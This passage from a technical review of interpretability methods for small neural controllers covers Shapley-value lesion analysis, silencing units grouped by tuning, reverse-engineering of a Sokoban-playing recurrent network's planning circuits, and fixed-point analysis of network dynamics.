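Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a ten-neuron network they had built by hand to be difficult. Silencing neurons one at a time missed three that could substitute for one another. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high score to a neuron that had no effect. The algorithm avoided both mistakes using 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of silenced neurons, and its predictions for a test set of 230 combinations correlated with measured performance at 0.998.

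The researchers then analysed three of the evolved foraging controllers. To separate a motor neuron's role in the computation from its role in moving the agent, they disconnected it from the rest of the network but let it keep driving the motors. The command neuron contributed heavily in all three controllers. The motor neurons contributed almost nothing in the agent that sensed its position, but mattered in the other two, whose memory relied on feedback from them. These results matched what the researchers already knew about how the agents worked. The predictions for 100 combinations in each controller correlated above 0.99 with the measured results.

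They also measured how concentrated the contributions were, on a scale from 0 (every neuron contributes equally) to 1 (only one neuron contributes). The agent that sensed its position scored 0.56, and the other two scored 0.35 and 0.47. So even with a command neuron, other neurons contributed substantially.

The method assumes that one weighted sum can describe every combination of units, which is false for the three-unit controller. B alone does better than C alone, so B's contribution would have to be larger than C's. But A with C does better than A with B, so C's contribution would also have to be larger than B's. The Shapley value avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about how units combine.

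*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) questioned whether single lesions are adequate even for simple systems. Keinan and colleagues (*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates Shapley values from the results of silencing many combinations of units. They demonstrated it on a model of a neural system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of the brain. The early versions needed a measured or estimated performance for every combination, which limited them to small networks. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) presented versions for larger networks and applied them to foraging controllers with up to 100 neural elements.

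### A small network that plays Space Invaders

The most detailed comparison of the two approaches comes from Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. They evolved a network with 19 neurons and 51 connections to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It received 12 numbers summarising two frames and had six output neurons, one for each action. The network played poorly, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a person. But it did use its input, because its score fell to 175 when it received noise instead.

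Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced every neuron and cut every connection, one at a time, and then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. The two methods disagreed most about neuron 0 and the connections into it:

| Element | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | Almost none | Highest of all neurons |
| Neuron 0's connection to itself | Largest loss of all connections | Highest of all connections |
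| Connection from input −4 to neuron 0 | Almost none | Strongly negative |

Among the single lesions, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Puzzlingly, silencing the whole neuron did no harm, even though it removes that connection and ten others.

Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing. Input −4 excites it, and a negative self-connection keeps it from becoming too active. If we cut only the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes overactive, and the agent stops moving and firing. If we also cut the connection from input −4, the agent plays normally again. Neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect when a second lesion reverses the impairment caused by the first.

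A simplified version shows where the negative value comes from. Suppose performance is 0 when the input connection works without the self-connection, and 1 in the other three cases. Restoring the self-connection adds 1 if the input connection is already working and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Restoring the input connection subtracts 1 if the self-connection is still missing and nothing otherwise, so its value is −0.5. Yet removing only the input connection from the intact agent leaves performance at 1, so a negative value doesn't mean that removing the element would help the intact agent.

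This mechanism explains the connection results well, but it doesn't explain why neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons. Silencing neuron 0 removes both connections at once, so it can't cause the overactivity. The neuron's high value must come from what happens when other neurons are silenced too.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the activities of all the neurons. Lesions that changed these correlations more also lowered the score more. The changes in correlation had no relation to the Shapley values, however, so someone who had only the two lesion results could wrongly take each as confirmation of the other. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) followed contributions over time and again found that a unit's activity need not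 indicate how much it contributes.

Because a Shapley value averages over combinations, it doesn't show which units depend on each other. We can measure this by calculating the Shapley value of a pair treated as one unit, then subtracting each member's Shapley value when the other is silent. In the three-unit controller, this gives 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.8 for A and B, which are redundant, and 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.2 for A and C, which are complementary.

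In the Space Invaders network, the strongest positive interaction was between neuron 0's self-connection and its connection from input −4. Fakhar and Hilgetag found other paradoxical pairs, but the number of such pairs is uncertain because the analysis used only 100 orders and an arbitrary cutoff for a strong interaction. The main pair, however, is also supported by a mechanism.

### What a contribution score leaves out

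A Shapley value quantifies a unit's contribution to one chosen measure of performance, but it doesn't identify what the unit computes. In the made-up dot-task controller, for example, silencing either the accumulator or the relay lowers performance from 88% to 50%. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.19, half of that drop, although they do different jobs. Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the scores as a guide to which elements to study next. They found the mechanism behind the paradoxical effect by looking at the connections and activity of the elements that stood out.

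The ranking also depends on the chosen measure, since a unit that biases the agent towards one side may barely affect average reward. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to outputs with thousands of parts, such as the pixels of a generated image, and calculates a unit's contribution to each part. In a controller, the same approach could measure each unit's contribution to the probability of each action. As with single lesions, the results depend on what replaces a silenced unit's activity.

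Another problem is that most of the comparisons behind a Shapley value involve badly damaged networks. A unit is equally likely to come at any position in a random order, so for a controller with 250 units, 90% of the comparisons have at least 25 other units silent. If the agent can't function with that much damage, most of the credits are poor evidence of how it works when intact.

High Shapley values can still identify units that matter to the intact network. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou scored the pattern-detecting filters in Inception-v3, a large image-recognition network. Removing only the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed its accuracy. A similar check is easy to run in a controller by silencing the highest-ranked units together and comparing the damage with that caused by silencing the same number of randomly chosen units.

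### Weakly correlated units that act together

Meyes and colleagues showed how redundancy appears in a larger network trained by reward, using pole-balancing and pendulum agents. The actor had 400 units in its first layer and 300 in its second. They silenced blocks of neighbouring units covering 5% to 90% of one layer, moving the block ten units at a time.

The agent that only had to balance a pole generally kept its full reward when up to half of its first layer was silenced. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the silenced units may contribute nothing, or that other units may carry the same information. Silencing one block at a time can't distinguish these explanations, but computing Shapley values for the blocks could, because blocks that never contribute would get zero and blocks that can replace each other would get positive values, as A and B do.

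Even small lesions sometimes made the agent fail. When it had to swing the pole up before balancing it, silencing units 100 to 119 in the first layer was enough. The remaining units then correlated more strongly with the agent's actions than they had in the intact network. Silencing units 270 to 289 also made the agent fail, but the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the correlations in that case.

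In the intact agent, single units correlated only weakly with the action, but their joint activity was closely related to it. Meyes and colleagues used UMAP to plot the layer's activity at each step as a point on a flat map, with similar patterns close together. While the agent balanced the pole, the points alternated between two paths, one for each direction of the cart's movement. In an example where the damaged agent couldn't keep the pole up, the two paths never formed.

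Meyes and colleagues conclude that these patterns are essential to the task, but the lesions don't establish this. An agent that drops the pole receives different observations, so its activity would look different even if the silenced units had nothing to do with the two paths. A better test would replay the intact agent's observations to the damaged network and check whether the paths still form.

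They also suggest that the same state may produce different activity depending on when it occurs in the episode. That can't happen in this actor, which has no recurrence and so no memory. If its activity differs between two steps, its observations must differ too, perhaps only in the direction the pole is starting to fall.

### Silencing units according to what they encode

We can also group units by their tuning and silence each group, instead of silencing neighbouring units. *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this in recurrent networks modelled on the part of the mouse brain that processes taste. Thirteen mice tasted one of eight mixtures of sugar and salt, waited about three seconds, and then licked a spout on the left or right to report which taste was stronger. The researchers recorded 626 neurons over 23 sessions.

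They trained one network for each session. About 17% of its units had to reproduce the activity of the recorded neurons, while the rest were free to develop any activity that helped. The networks learned through supervised training on the correct choices and the recorded activity, so the results are better evidence about the method than about controllers trained by reward. After training, the researchers added enough noise to the input to bring each network's accuracy close to that of its mouse.

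They then sorted the 3,681 units by how their activity varied with the mixture:

| Type of unit | What its activity follows | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The concentration of sugar or salt | 24.2% |
| Step-perception | Which taste is stronger | 26.8% |
| Step-choice | Which side the network will choose | 25.5% |
| Other | None of these patterns | 56.8% |

Error trials distinguished the step-perception units from the step-choice units, because on those trials the chosen side did not match the stronger taste. The shares of units of each type add up to more than 100% because a unit could belong to different types at different times in the trial.

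Silencing any of the first three groups for the whole trial significantly reduced accuracy. Silencing the "other" units had no significant effect, although they made up more than half of the network. Silencing them also left the main patterns of population activity for taste and choice almost unchanged, while silencing any of the three smaller groups disrupted those patterns. This is good evidence that the damage didn't come simply from removing a large number of units.

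The silencing result is weaker evidence that each type has its own role, because the groups overlap heavily. The 1,589 units with at least one label had 2,815 labels in total, or about 1.8 each. Silencing the linear units therefore also silences many units that encode the choice at another time.

Lang and colleagues partly addressed this by silencing units only while they showed a given pattern. Accuracy fell when they silenced linear units during the first 1.2 seconds after the taste arrived, or either kind of step unit during the last 1.2 seconds before the decision. Silencing linear units late or step units early had no significant effect. This fits a network that first represents the mixture and then turns it into a choice.

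The exclusion of some networks also weakens the claim that the "other" units are dispensable. Some silenced networks chose the same side on nearly every trial, and the researchers excluded any network that did so in any condition, leaving only 14 of the 23 in the main analysis. If silencing the "other" units had caused this behavior in a network, the main analysis would have left that network out.

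The "other" group may also contain many units that hardly respond during the task. Only 29.4% of the group's units responded to taste, and 23.4% changed their activity before the choice. A fairer comparison would silence groups with similar average activity and similar output weights.

The result also leaves open whether the "other" units can partly replace the rest, as A and B can replace each other. Shapley values could show this if we first divided the units into groups that don't overlap. The three labels allow eight such groups, including one for units with no label, so we would need to test only 256 combinations of groups in each network.

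## Tracing the connections that build a decision

Silencing groups of units can show that a decision depends on them, but not how the decision forms in them. To learn that, we have to trace the connections from the input to the units and from the units to the action. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) does this for a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network has 1.29 million weights, but most of its units are copies of one another, so it is much easier to interpret than we would expect from its size.

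### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner can't be moved, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 board whose outer squares are all walls. The agent loses 0.1 for each move. It earns 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level.

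In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the network by reward on 900,000 levels. It then solved 99.3% of new levels of the same kind, 76.6% of a medium-difficulty set and 42.8% of a hard set. Making the agent stand still for the first six steps raised its success rate on the hard set to 49.7%, which suggests that recurrent activity before the first move improves its play. The decision to look for in this network is therefore a plan for a whole sequence of pushes.

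The design comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). It has three stacked LSTM layers. In each layer, every square of the board has its own small LSTM of 32 units. Apart from one shortcut, these units receive input only from their own square and the eight around it, and the weights are the same on every square. Layers with this arrangement are called convolutional.

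A channel is one of the 32 unit types in a layer, repeated on every square of the board. Its activity at any moment is a 10-by-10 map with one value per square. The three layers contain 9,600 units but only 96 channels. One channel affects another through a kernel, a 3-by-3 block of weights. If a kernel's only nonzero weight is a 1 in the middle of its left column, the second channel receives, on each square, the first channel's value from one square to the left.

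The network runs all three layers three times before each move and feeds the last layer's output back into the first, so each move follows nine layers of computation. Activity spreads by one square per layer, except through the shortcut, which gives every square the mean and maximum of each channel over the board. An extra input marks the board's edge. At the end, a dense layer of 256 units turns the last layer's activity into action probabilities and the critic's prediction.

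The output gate in these LSTM units ranges from −1 to 1 instead of the standard 0 to 1, so it can flip the sign of a stored value. The cell state matters less than the hidden state. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, the solve rate fell by about 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. Most of the memory therefore passes through the hidden state and the recurrent kernels, and they concentrated their analysis there.

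### What decoders had already shown

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had found plans in a network of the same design, which they trained separately on a symbolic version of an 8-by-8 board. They gave every square two labels: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". These labels aren't known until the episode ends, so a decoder that reads them from earlier activity is reading a prediction.

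The decoder for each square used only the 32 cell-state values at that square, and it did far better than one that read the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores its plan for a square in the cell state at that square. The decoded labels, drawn as arrows over the whole board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the first few steps, the arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a short but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it.

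To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the decoder's weights for "never" to the activity along the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along the long route in 56.2% to 80.6%. Adding random weights of a similar size produced the long route in at most 34% of levels on average. Results varied widely between sets of random weights, and the 200 levels for each kind of route were rotations and reflections of only 25 originals. Still, the gap between the decoder's weights and random ones is wide enough to make a good case that the decoded plan affects behaviour.

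These decoders did not show which channels hold the plan or how it got there. The claim that the plan grows from both ends was based on watching the arrows. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used decoders on the network studied here and also redirected boxes, but they found no sign that the network assigns values to competing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search by comparing plans.

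### Reading the channels directly

In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the map of every channel while the network played. They sorted the channels into seven groups:

| Group | What the map shows | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will go in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will go in one particular direction | 10 |
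| Combined path | A mixture of planned directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next move, marked at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next move, marked on every square | 4 |
| Entity | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | Nothing they could interpret | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. Their maps need some adjustment before they can be read, because many are shifted a square or two from the board and some mark the plan with negative values. The researchers found each channel's shift by trying 25 options and keeping the one that best matched the board and the agent's future moves.

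Reading the path channels separately revealed a distinction that earlier decoders had hidden: short-term channels predict roughly the next ten moves, while long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Suppose one box will cross a square going right, and another will later cross the same square going down. A short-term "right" channel holds the first push while a long-term "down" channel holds the second. The active "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel by closing its input gate. After the first push, this inhibition ends and the second push moves into the short-term "down" channel. Bush and colleagues' decoder reported only the next push off each square, so it would have missed the second push.

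The labels leave much of the channels' activity unexplained. When a regression used the current board and the future moves that the labels refer to, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the activity of box-movement channels. The average was 0.21 when it used the current board alone, so these channels do carry information about the future.

### Clearing the memory and changing the move

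If the path channels store the plan from one move to the next, erasing their memory should hurt the agent's performance more than erasing the memory of other channels. To erase a channel's memory, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network on the previous observation from an empty memory and copied the resulting values into that channel. This keeps what the channel can compute from a single observation and removes anything older. Setting the channel to zero would be a poor test because it would remove both.

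| Channels cleared | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The second row controls for the number of channels cleared. There are more path channels than other channels, so some of the difference between clearing all of one group and all of the other could come from group size. With 37 channels in each group, clearing the path channels still had about four times the effect. Clearing the other channels also had a measurable effect. Even with every path channel cleared, the network solved levels at about two-fifths of its normal rate, probably because it can rebuild many plans from the board before each move.

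Clearing memory doesn't measure how much a channel influences the current move. For that, the researchers edited channels according to their labels at 10,000 steps of play, trying to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
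| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, through the 2024 decoder | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, through the 2024 decoder | 20.7% |

The pooled next-action channels sit just before the dense layer that chooses the action, so their near-perfect score shows how the network reads out its decision. They belong to the group whose memory hardly mattered, because the network recomputes them for every move. The score for box movement is more informative about the decision itself, since those channels act several stages earlier.

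The score for agent movement is low because these channels control the action only when the agent is walking without pushing a box. When it is pushing, the box-movement channels determine where it goes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested both kinds of step together, so attempts made during a push counted as failures. If the edits always worked during walking and never during pushing, a score of 53.2% would mean that the agent was pushing on 46.8% of the steps. Testing walking steps alone would show whether this accounts for the whole shortfall.

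The scoring is also lenient, because an edit counts as successful if it can produce any of the three alternative moves. If an edit made the agent choose at random among four moves, at least one of three attempts would hit its target 1 − (3/4)³ = 58% of the time. Scores of 86% or more are well above that figure, but 53.2% is below it, so the case for the agent-movement channels depends more on their maps and connections.

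### Computing a receptive field from the weights

A unit's receptive field is the part or pattern of the input that drives it. We usually estimate the field by presenting many inputs and recording the unit's responses. When the first stages of a network are linear, we can calculate it exactly from the weights.

Take a single row of squares, with s(x) = 1 if there is a target at position x and 0 otherwise. The first kernel computes

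e(x) = 2s(x) + s(x+1)

and the second computes

g(x) = e(x) − e(x+1)

Substituting the first into the second gives

g(x) = 2s(x) + s(x+1) − 2s(x+1) − s(x+2) = 2s(x) − s(x+1) − s(x+2)

Together, the two kernels act as one kernel with weights 2, −1 and −1. A target on the unit's own square excites it, and a target one or two squares to the right inhibits it. Neither kernel alone shows this pattern. When there are several channels in between, we multiply the weights along each route and add the products.

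Two kernels of widths m and n combine into one of width m + n − 1. The Sokoban network passes the board through two 4-by-4 kernels with no nonlinearity between them, which gives a combined kernel of width 7. A 3-by-3 kernel then connects the result to each LSTM gate, which widens it to 9. So the direct effect of the board on any gate of any channel is a 9-by-9 kernel for each of the three colours in the image, or 243 weights.

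Combining the weights also removes an ambiguity. We could mix the intermediate channels in almost any way and undo the mixing in the next kernel without changing what the network does, so the intermediate weights have no fixed meaning. The combined weights are the same however the channels are mixed.

The calculation ends at the gate, where the network applies a nonlinear function. It covers only the direct route from the current image, not input that reaches the gate through recurrent connections. In the simplest recurrent controller, the input goes straight to the units, so each row of the input weight matrix U is already a receptive field in this sense.

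### How a plan starts and grows

The combined kernels of the box-movement channels show how plans start. In a "right" channel, a box excites squares to its right, where it would go if the agent kept pushing it. A target excites squares to its left, from which a rightward push would bring a box closer. The network therefore starts building routes from both boxes and targets as soon as it receives the board. The weights provide direct evidence for what Bush and colleagues had inferred from decoded arrows.

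Recurrent kernels then extend the routes. Some copy activity one square further in the channel's direction, and others copy it one square back. A third kind passes activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

We can follow this by hand on a small board. Blank squares are floor:

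| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | | wall |
| 2 | | box | | | wall |
| 3 | | wall | wall | | wall |
| 4 | | | wall | target | wall |

The box has to go right twice and then down twice. We need only two channels, "right" and "down", and some invented rules. Right starts at 1 on the box's square, b2, and down starts at 1 on d3, the square above the target. At each update, a value passes 0.8 of itself straight on and 0.4 of itself into a turn. Values from the box travel forwards along the route, and values from the target travel backwards. On the squares that matter, this gives:

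| | Right at b2 | Right at c2 | Right at d2 | Down at d2 | Down at d3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Update 2 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.64 | 1.12 | 1 |

At the first update, the box's route reaches c2 and the target's route reaches d2. At the second, the routes meet, and the box's route adds 0.64 for going straight and 0.32 for turning down at d2. Down already has 0.8 there from the target, so its total is 1.12, compared with 0.64 for going straight. In the same way, the target's route adds 0.32 for going right at c2. The stronger direction on each square now gives the full solution: right, right, down, down.

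If the target were much further down column d, its route would not have reached d2 yet. Right would then lead at d2 by 0.64 to 0.32, and the plan would run into the wall at e2.

### How a plan stops and how the network prunes it

When a route reaches a target, the extension kernels keep pushing activity onto the target's square and beyond. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the input and the entity channels send negative contributions to the same squares, which cancel the excess activity. Similar signals stop routes at boxes and walls.

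A wall can also undo part of a route that the network has already drawn. In the channel the researchers examined most closely, the output gate is strongly negative on wall squares, so activity that arrives there comes out negative. The extension kernels then carry it back along the route, just as they would carry positive activity. In the made-up example, if the value at e2 becomes −1, it passes −0.8 back to d2, where the value for right falls from 0.64 to −0.16. The value for down, at 0.32, is now higher, so the route turns down at d2.

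The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 level in which the first route led to a dead end. Normally, the network abandoned the route and found another. When they forced the negative values near the wall to be positive, the plan went straight through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for moments when a planned square lost more than half its activity in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other causes of negative activity in short-term channels, which they did not filter out.

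One of those causes is competition between directions. On any one square, each short-term box channel excites itself and inhibits the channels for other directions, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. Long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so they can store a later push in a different direction. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a few steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The pattern of self-excitation and mutual inhibition was present after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

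These kernels explain the behaviour well on average, but individual kernels vary. Of those linking "down" channels to one another, many show the ideal pattern, but most do not. The clear pattern comes from combining many kernels, and the causal tests justify treating the combination as a mechanism.

### From the plan to a move

To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so one kernel copies a "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which draw routes from the agent to the boxes. The grid next-action channels then pick out the planned direction at the agent's current square. The network spreads this direction over the whole board by taking a maximum, and the dense layer receives it from the pooled next-action channels.

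After the move, the new image shows the agent and perhaps a box on different squares. The input kernels respond to the agent and box with the opposite sign from the plan and erase the arrow the agent has just followed. The rest of the plan stays in place for the next move.

### Is this a search?

Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a transition model, a rule for how each action changes the state of the game. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the conference version of the work, describes them as part of such a model. The second description fits the evidence better, because the kernels encode where a push moves a box, but the network handles each box separately and has no single representation of the whole board.

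They also compare the strength of a route's activity to a value function, because that strength determines which route survives. This may explain why the 2024 decoders did not find a separate value for each plan. But the comparison is loose, because the strength does not reflect the route's length, even though training penalized the agent for every move.

The researchers showed this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, because that route's activity was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one. So the network usually picks short routes because they connect first. It compares alternatives by racing growing routes against each other, whereas a conventional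 search scores finished plans and picks the best.

### Scaling the kernels to solve larger levels

If the account is right, it should predict where the network fails and how to fix it. Replacing the dense layer with a small linear readout lets the network run on boards larger than the ones it trained on. With this change, it solved a zigzag level up to 15 by 15 but no larger, and the dead-end level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. Maps of the box-movement channels showed that it failed because activity faded as routes grew, and plans did not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

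Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the recurrent kernels by a constant. According to the main text, a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level. But the appendix describing the experiment gives the factor as 1.2, and shows the network with a factor of 1.4 stuck in a loop on a level of that size, its activity changing chaotically. The appendix is more specific, so 1.2 is probably correct. With the same factor, the network also solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25.

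The factor has to be chosen carefully. If each square of extension keeps 80% of the activity, only 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the share kept per square to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so activity grows with distance until the nonlinear functions limit it, and a wrong route may become too strong to prune.

A single change suggested by the mechanism lets the network solve levels four times the width of the training boards, which is good evidence that fading activity caused the failures. It is weaker evidence about the role of the path channels in particular, because scaling only their kernels worked less well than scaling all the recurrent kernels. This suggests that other channels help to maintain the plan.

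### Why the account is partial

The 21 unlabelled channels make up more than a fifth of the network, and the paper is inconsistent about how much they matter. The appendix describes them as not very useful, but according to the main text they are sometimes important and seem to play a role in harder levels. The regression described earlier supports the main text. Adding future moves raised its correlation with these channels from 0.16 to 0.40, so they probably contain some information about the plan in a form nobody has worked out.

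Some of the network's behaviour is also unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how the network decides when to switch, or why routes tend to grow towards nearby boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. They call their work a partial reverse-engineering because of these gaps and because it covers only one design and one game, although they found similar channels and kernels in four more training runs.

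### What convolution makes easier

The analysis depended heavily on the network's convolutional structure. A convolutional layer with 32 channels needs 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 recurrent weights for one gate, while a densely connected layer with the same 3,200 units would need about 10.2 million. The convolutional layer uses the same nine weights from one channel to another at every position on the board, so understanding those weights is enough to understand that connection everywhere.

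We also know from the layout where each unit belongs on the board. Once we have corrected for the shift, we can lay a channel's activity over the board and see a route. In a dense controller, the unit for a given square could be anywhere in the list, or might not exist. Influence is also harder to follow in a dense controller. In the Sokoban network, a signal from a wall mostly has to travel back square by square, so we can watch it arrive.

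Part of the method still works in a dense controller. We can first measure each unit's tuning and sort the units by the place or direction they respond to. If the weights between units depend mainly on how far apart those places or directions are, we can average the weights into something like a kernel. Otherwise, we have to examine each unit's connections separately.

Convolution may also affect which mechanism training finds. Guez and colleagues found that, after a billion training steps, the convolutional design solved 99% of ordinary Sokoban levels, while an LSTM with the same number of layers and repeats but no convolution solved 74%. A network that applies the same local rule everywhere is well suited to growing routes one square at a time. The LSTM without convolution would have to learn that rule separately for every part of the board, and it may well have learned a different mechanism.

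## Analysing the network's dynamics when no single unit holds the decision

Most small controllers lack the repeating layout of the Sokoban network, and the decision may lie in a combination of units, none of which tracks it closely on its own. It then helps to treat the activity of the whole network as a single point and study how that point moves.

The network's state is a point in a space with one axis for every unit. At each step, the weights and the current input determine where the point moves next. A fixed point is a state that the network stays in while the input is constant. It is stable if the network returns to it after a small push, and unstable if the effect of the push grows. When a network has a stable fixed point for each of two choices, a boundary separates the states that lead to one choice from those that lead to the other.

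### One unit with two stable states

A single unit can already hold a decision in this way:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x)

With no input (x = 0), a fixed point satisfies h = tanh(2h), which has three solutions: −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The slope of the update at a fixed point, 2(1 − h²), is the factor by which a small deviation grows in one step. The slope is 2 at 0, so deviations double there. It is about 0.17 at ±0.96, so deviations shrink to about a sixth. The two outer states are therefore stable, and 0 is the boundary between them, so a unit that starts at 0.01 ends up at 0.96 and one that starts at −0.01 ends up at −0.96.

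A constant input moves all three points:

| Input | Lower stable state | Boundary | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | −0.92 | −0.26 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | −0.59 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | None | None | 0.99 |

As the input grows, the lower state and the boundary approach each other. They meet where the slope is 1, at h = −0.71, when the input is about 0.53. Above that input, only the upper state exists, so the unit settles there.

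With an input of 0.6, a unit that starts in the lower state takes 12 steps to pass zero. If the input ends after 11 steps, the activity is at −0.15 and falls back to −0.96, but with one more step of input it reaches 0.30, then climbs to 0.96 and stays there. A one-step pulse can also switch the unit if it is larger than about 1.92.

### Finding fixed points in a larger network

In the foraging agents, a single command neuron did the switching. Two units can also share the job:

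h₁(t+1) = tanh(1.2h₁(t) − 0.8h₂(t))

h₂(t+1) = tanh(1.2h₂(t) − 0.8h₁(t))

Suppose the activities start at 0.3 and 0.2. Over the next two steps, their difference grows from 0.1 to 0.20 and then 0.39, while their sum shrinks from 0.5 to 0.20 and then 0.08. They end up at 0.96 and −0.96. If we swap the starting values, the final values swap too. Both units start positive in both cases, so we can't predict the outcome from either unit's sign. The outcome depends on which activity is larger, and the boundary is the line where they are equal. Silencing one unit wouldn't remove the switch, because the other would still have stable states at about ±0.66.

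With a hundred units we can't draw the state space, so we have to search it:

1. Hold the input constant at a value that matters in the task, such as no motion on the screen.
2. Take a state from a recorded episode and measure how far the network would move from it in one step.
3. Adjust the state by gradient descent until that distance is practically zero.
4. Repeat from many other recorded states, because each search finds at most one fixed point.

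If F(h, x) is the network's next state, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

The search finds unstable fixed points as well as stable ones, which running the network forward would almost never do.

Next we linearise the network around each fixed point, which means replacing it with a linear system that behaves the same way for small deviations. The matrix of this system is the Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is how much unit i changes at the next step relative to a small change in unit j now. For a tanh network, this entry is (1 − hᵢ²)Wᵢⱼ, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from j to i. The Jacobian's eigenvectors are patterns of deviation that keep their shape over time, and each has an eigenvalue, the factor by which it grows or shrinks at each step.

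For the two units above, the Jacobian at zero has an eigenvalue of 2 for the difference and 0.4 for the sum. A fixed point like this, where one pattern grows and the rest shrink, typically lies on a boundary between two outcomes. The growing pattern shows which combination of units carries the choice there. A fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in magnitude.

An eigenvalue just below 1 gives the network a slowly fading memory, as a self-weight just below 1 does for a single unit. A line of fixed points, with an eigenvalue of about 1 along the line, can store a running total of evidence.

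The next state of an LSTM layer depends on both the hidden state and the cell state, so a search for fixed points in a layer of 128 units has to cover 256 numbers. The search can also stop at states where the network is still changing, but very slowly. These are not fixed points, though they may still explain behaviour in a short trial.

We also have to test the map on the running agent. We can push the network's state across the predicted boundary and see whether the choice changes, then apply a push of the same size parallel to the boundary. If only the first push changes the choice, the boundary is probably in the right place.

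### Tiny networks fitted to choices

We can draw the whole state space of a network with one or two units, so we don't need to search it. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used such networks to describe how animals and people learn from reward. They trained each network to predict a subject's next choice from the subject's earlier choices and their outcomes, rather than to earn reward itself, so the network copies the subject's strategy, including its mistakes.

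The study covered six tasks and eight datasets, from monkeys, rats, mice and almost 3,900 people. In the simplest task, two monkeys chose between an option rewarded 70% of the time and one rewarded 30%, and the reward rates swapped without warning. In the two-stage tasks, a choice usually led to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and the chance of reward depended on the place.

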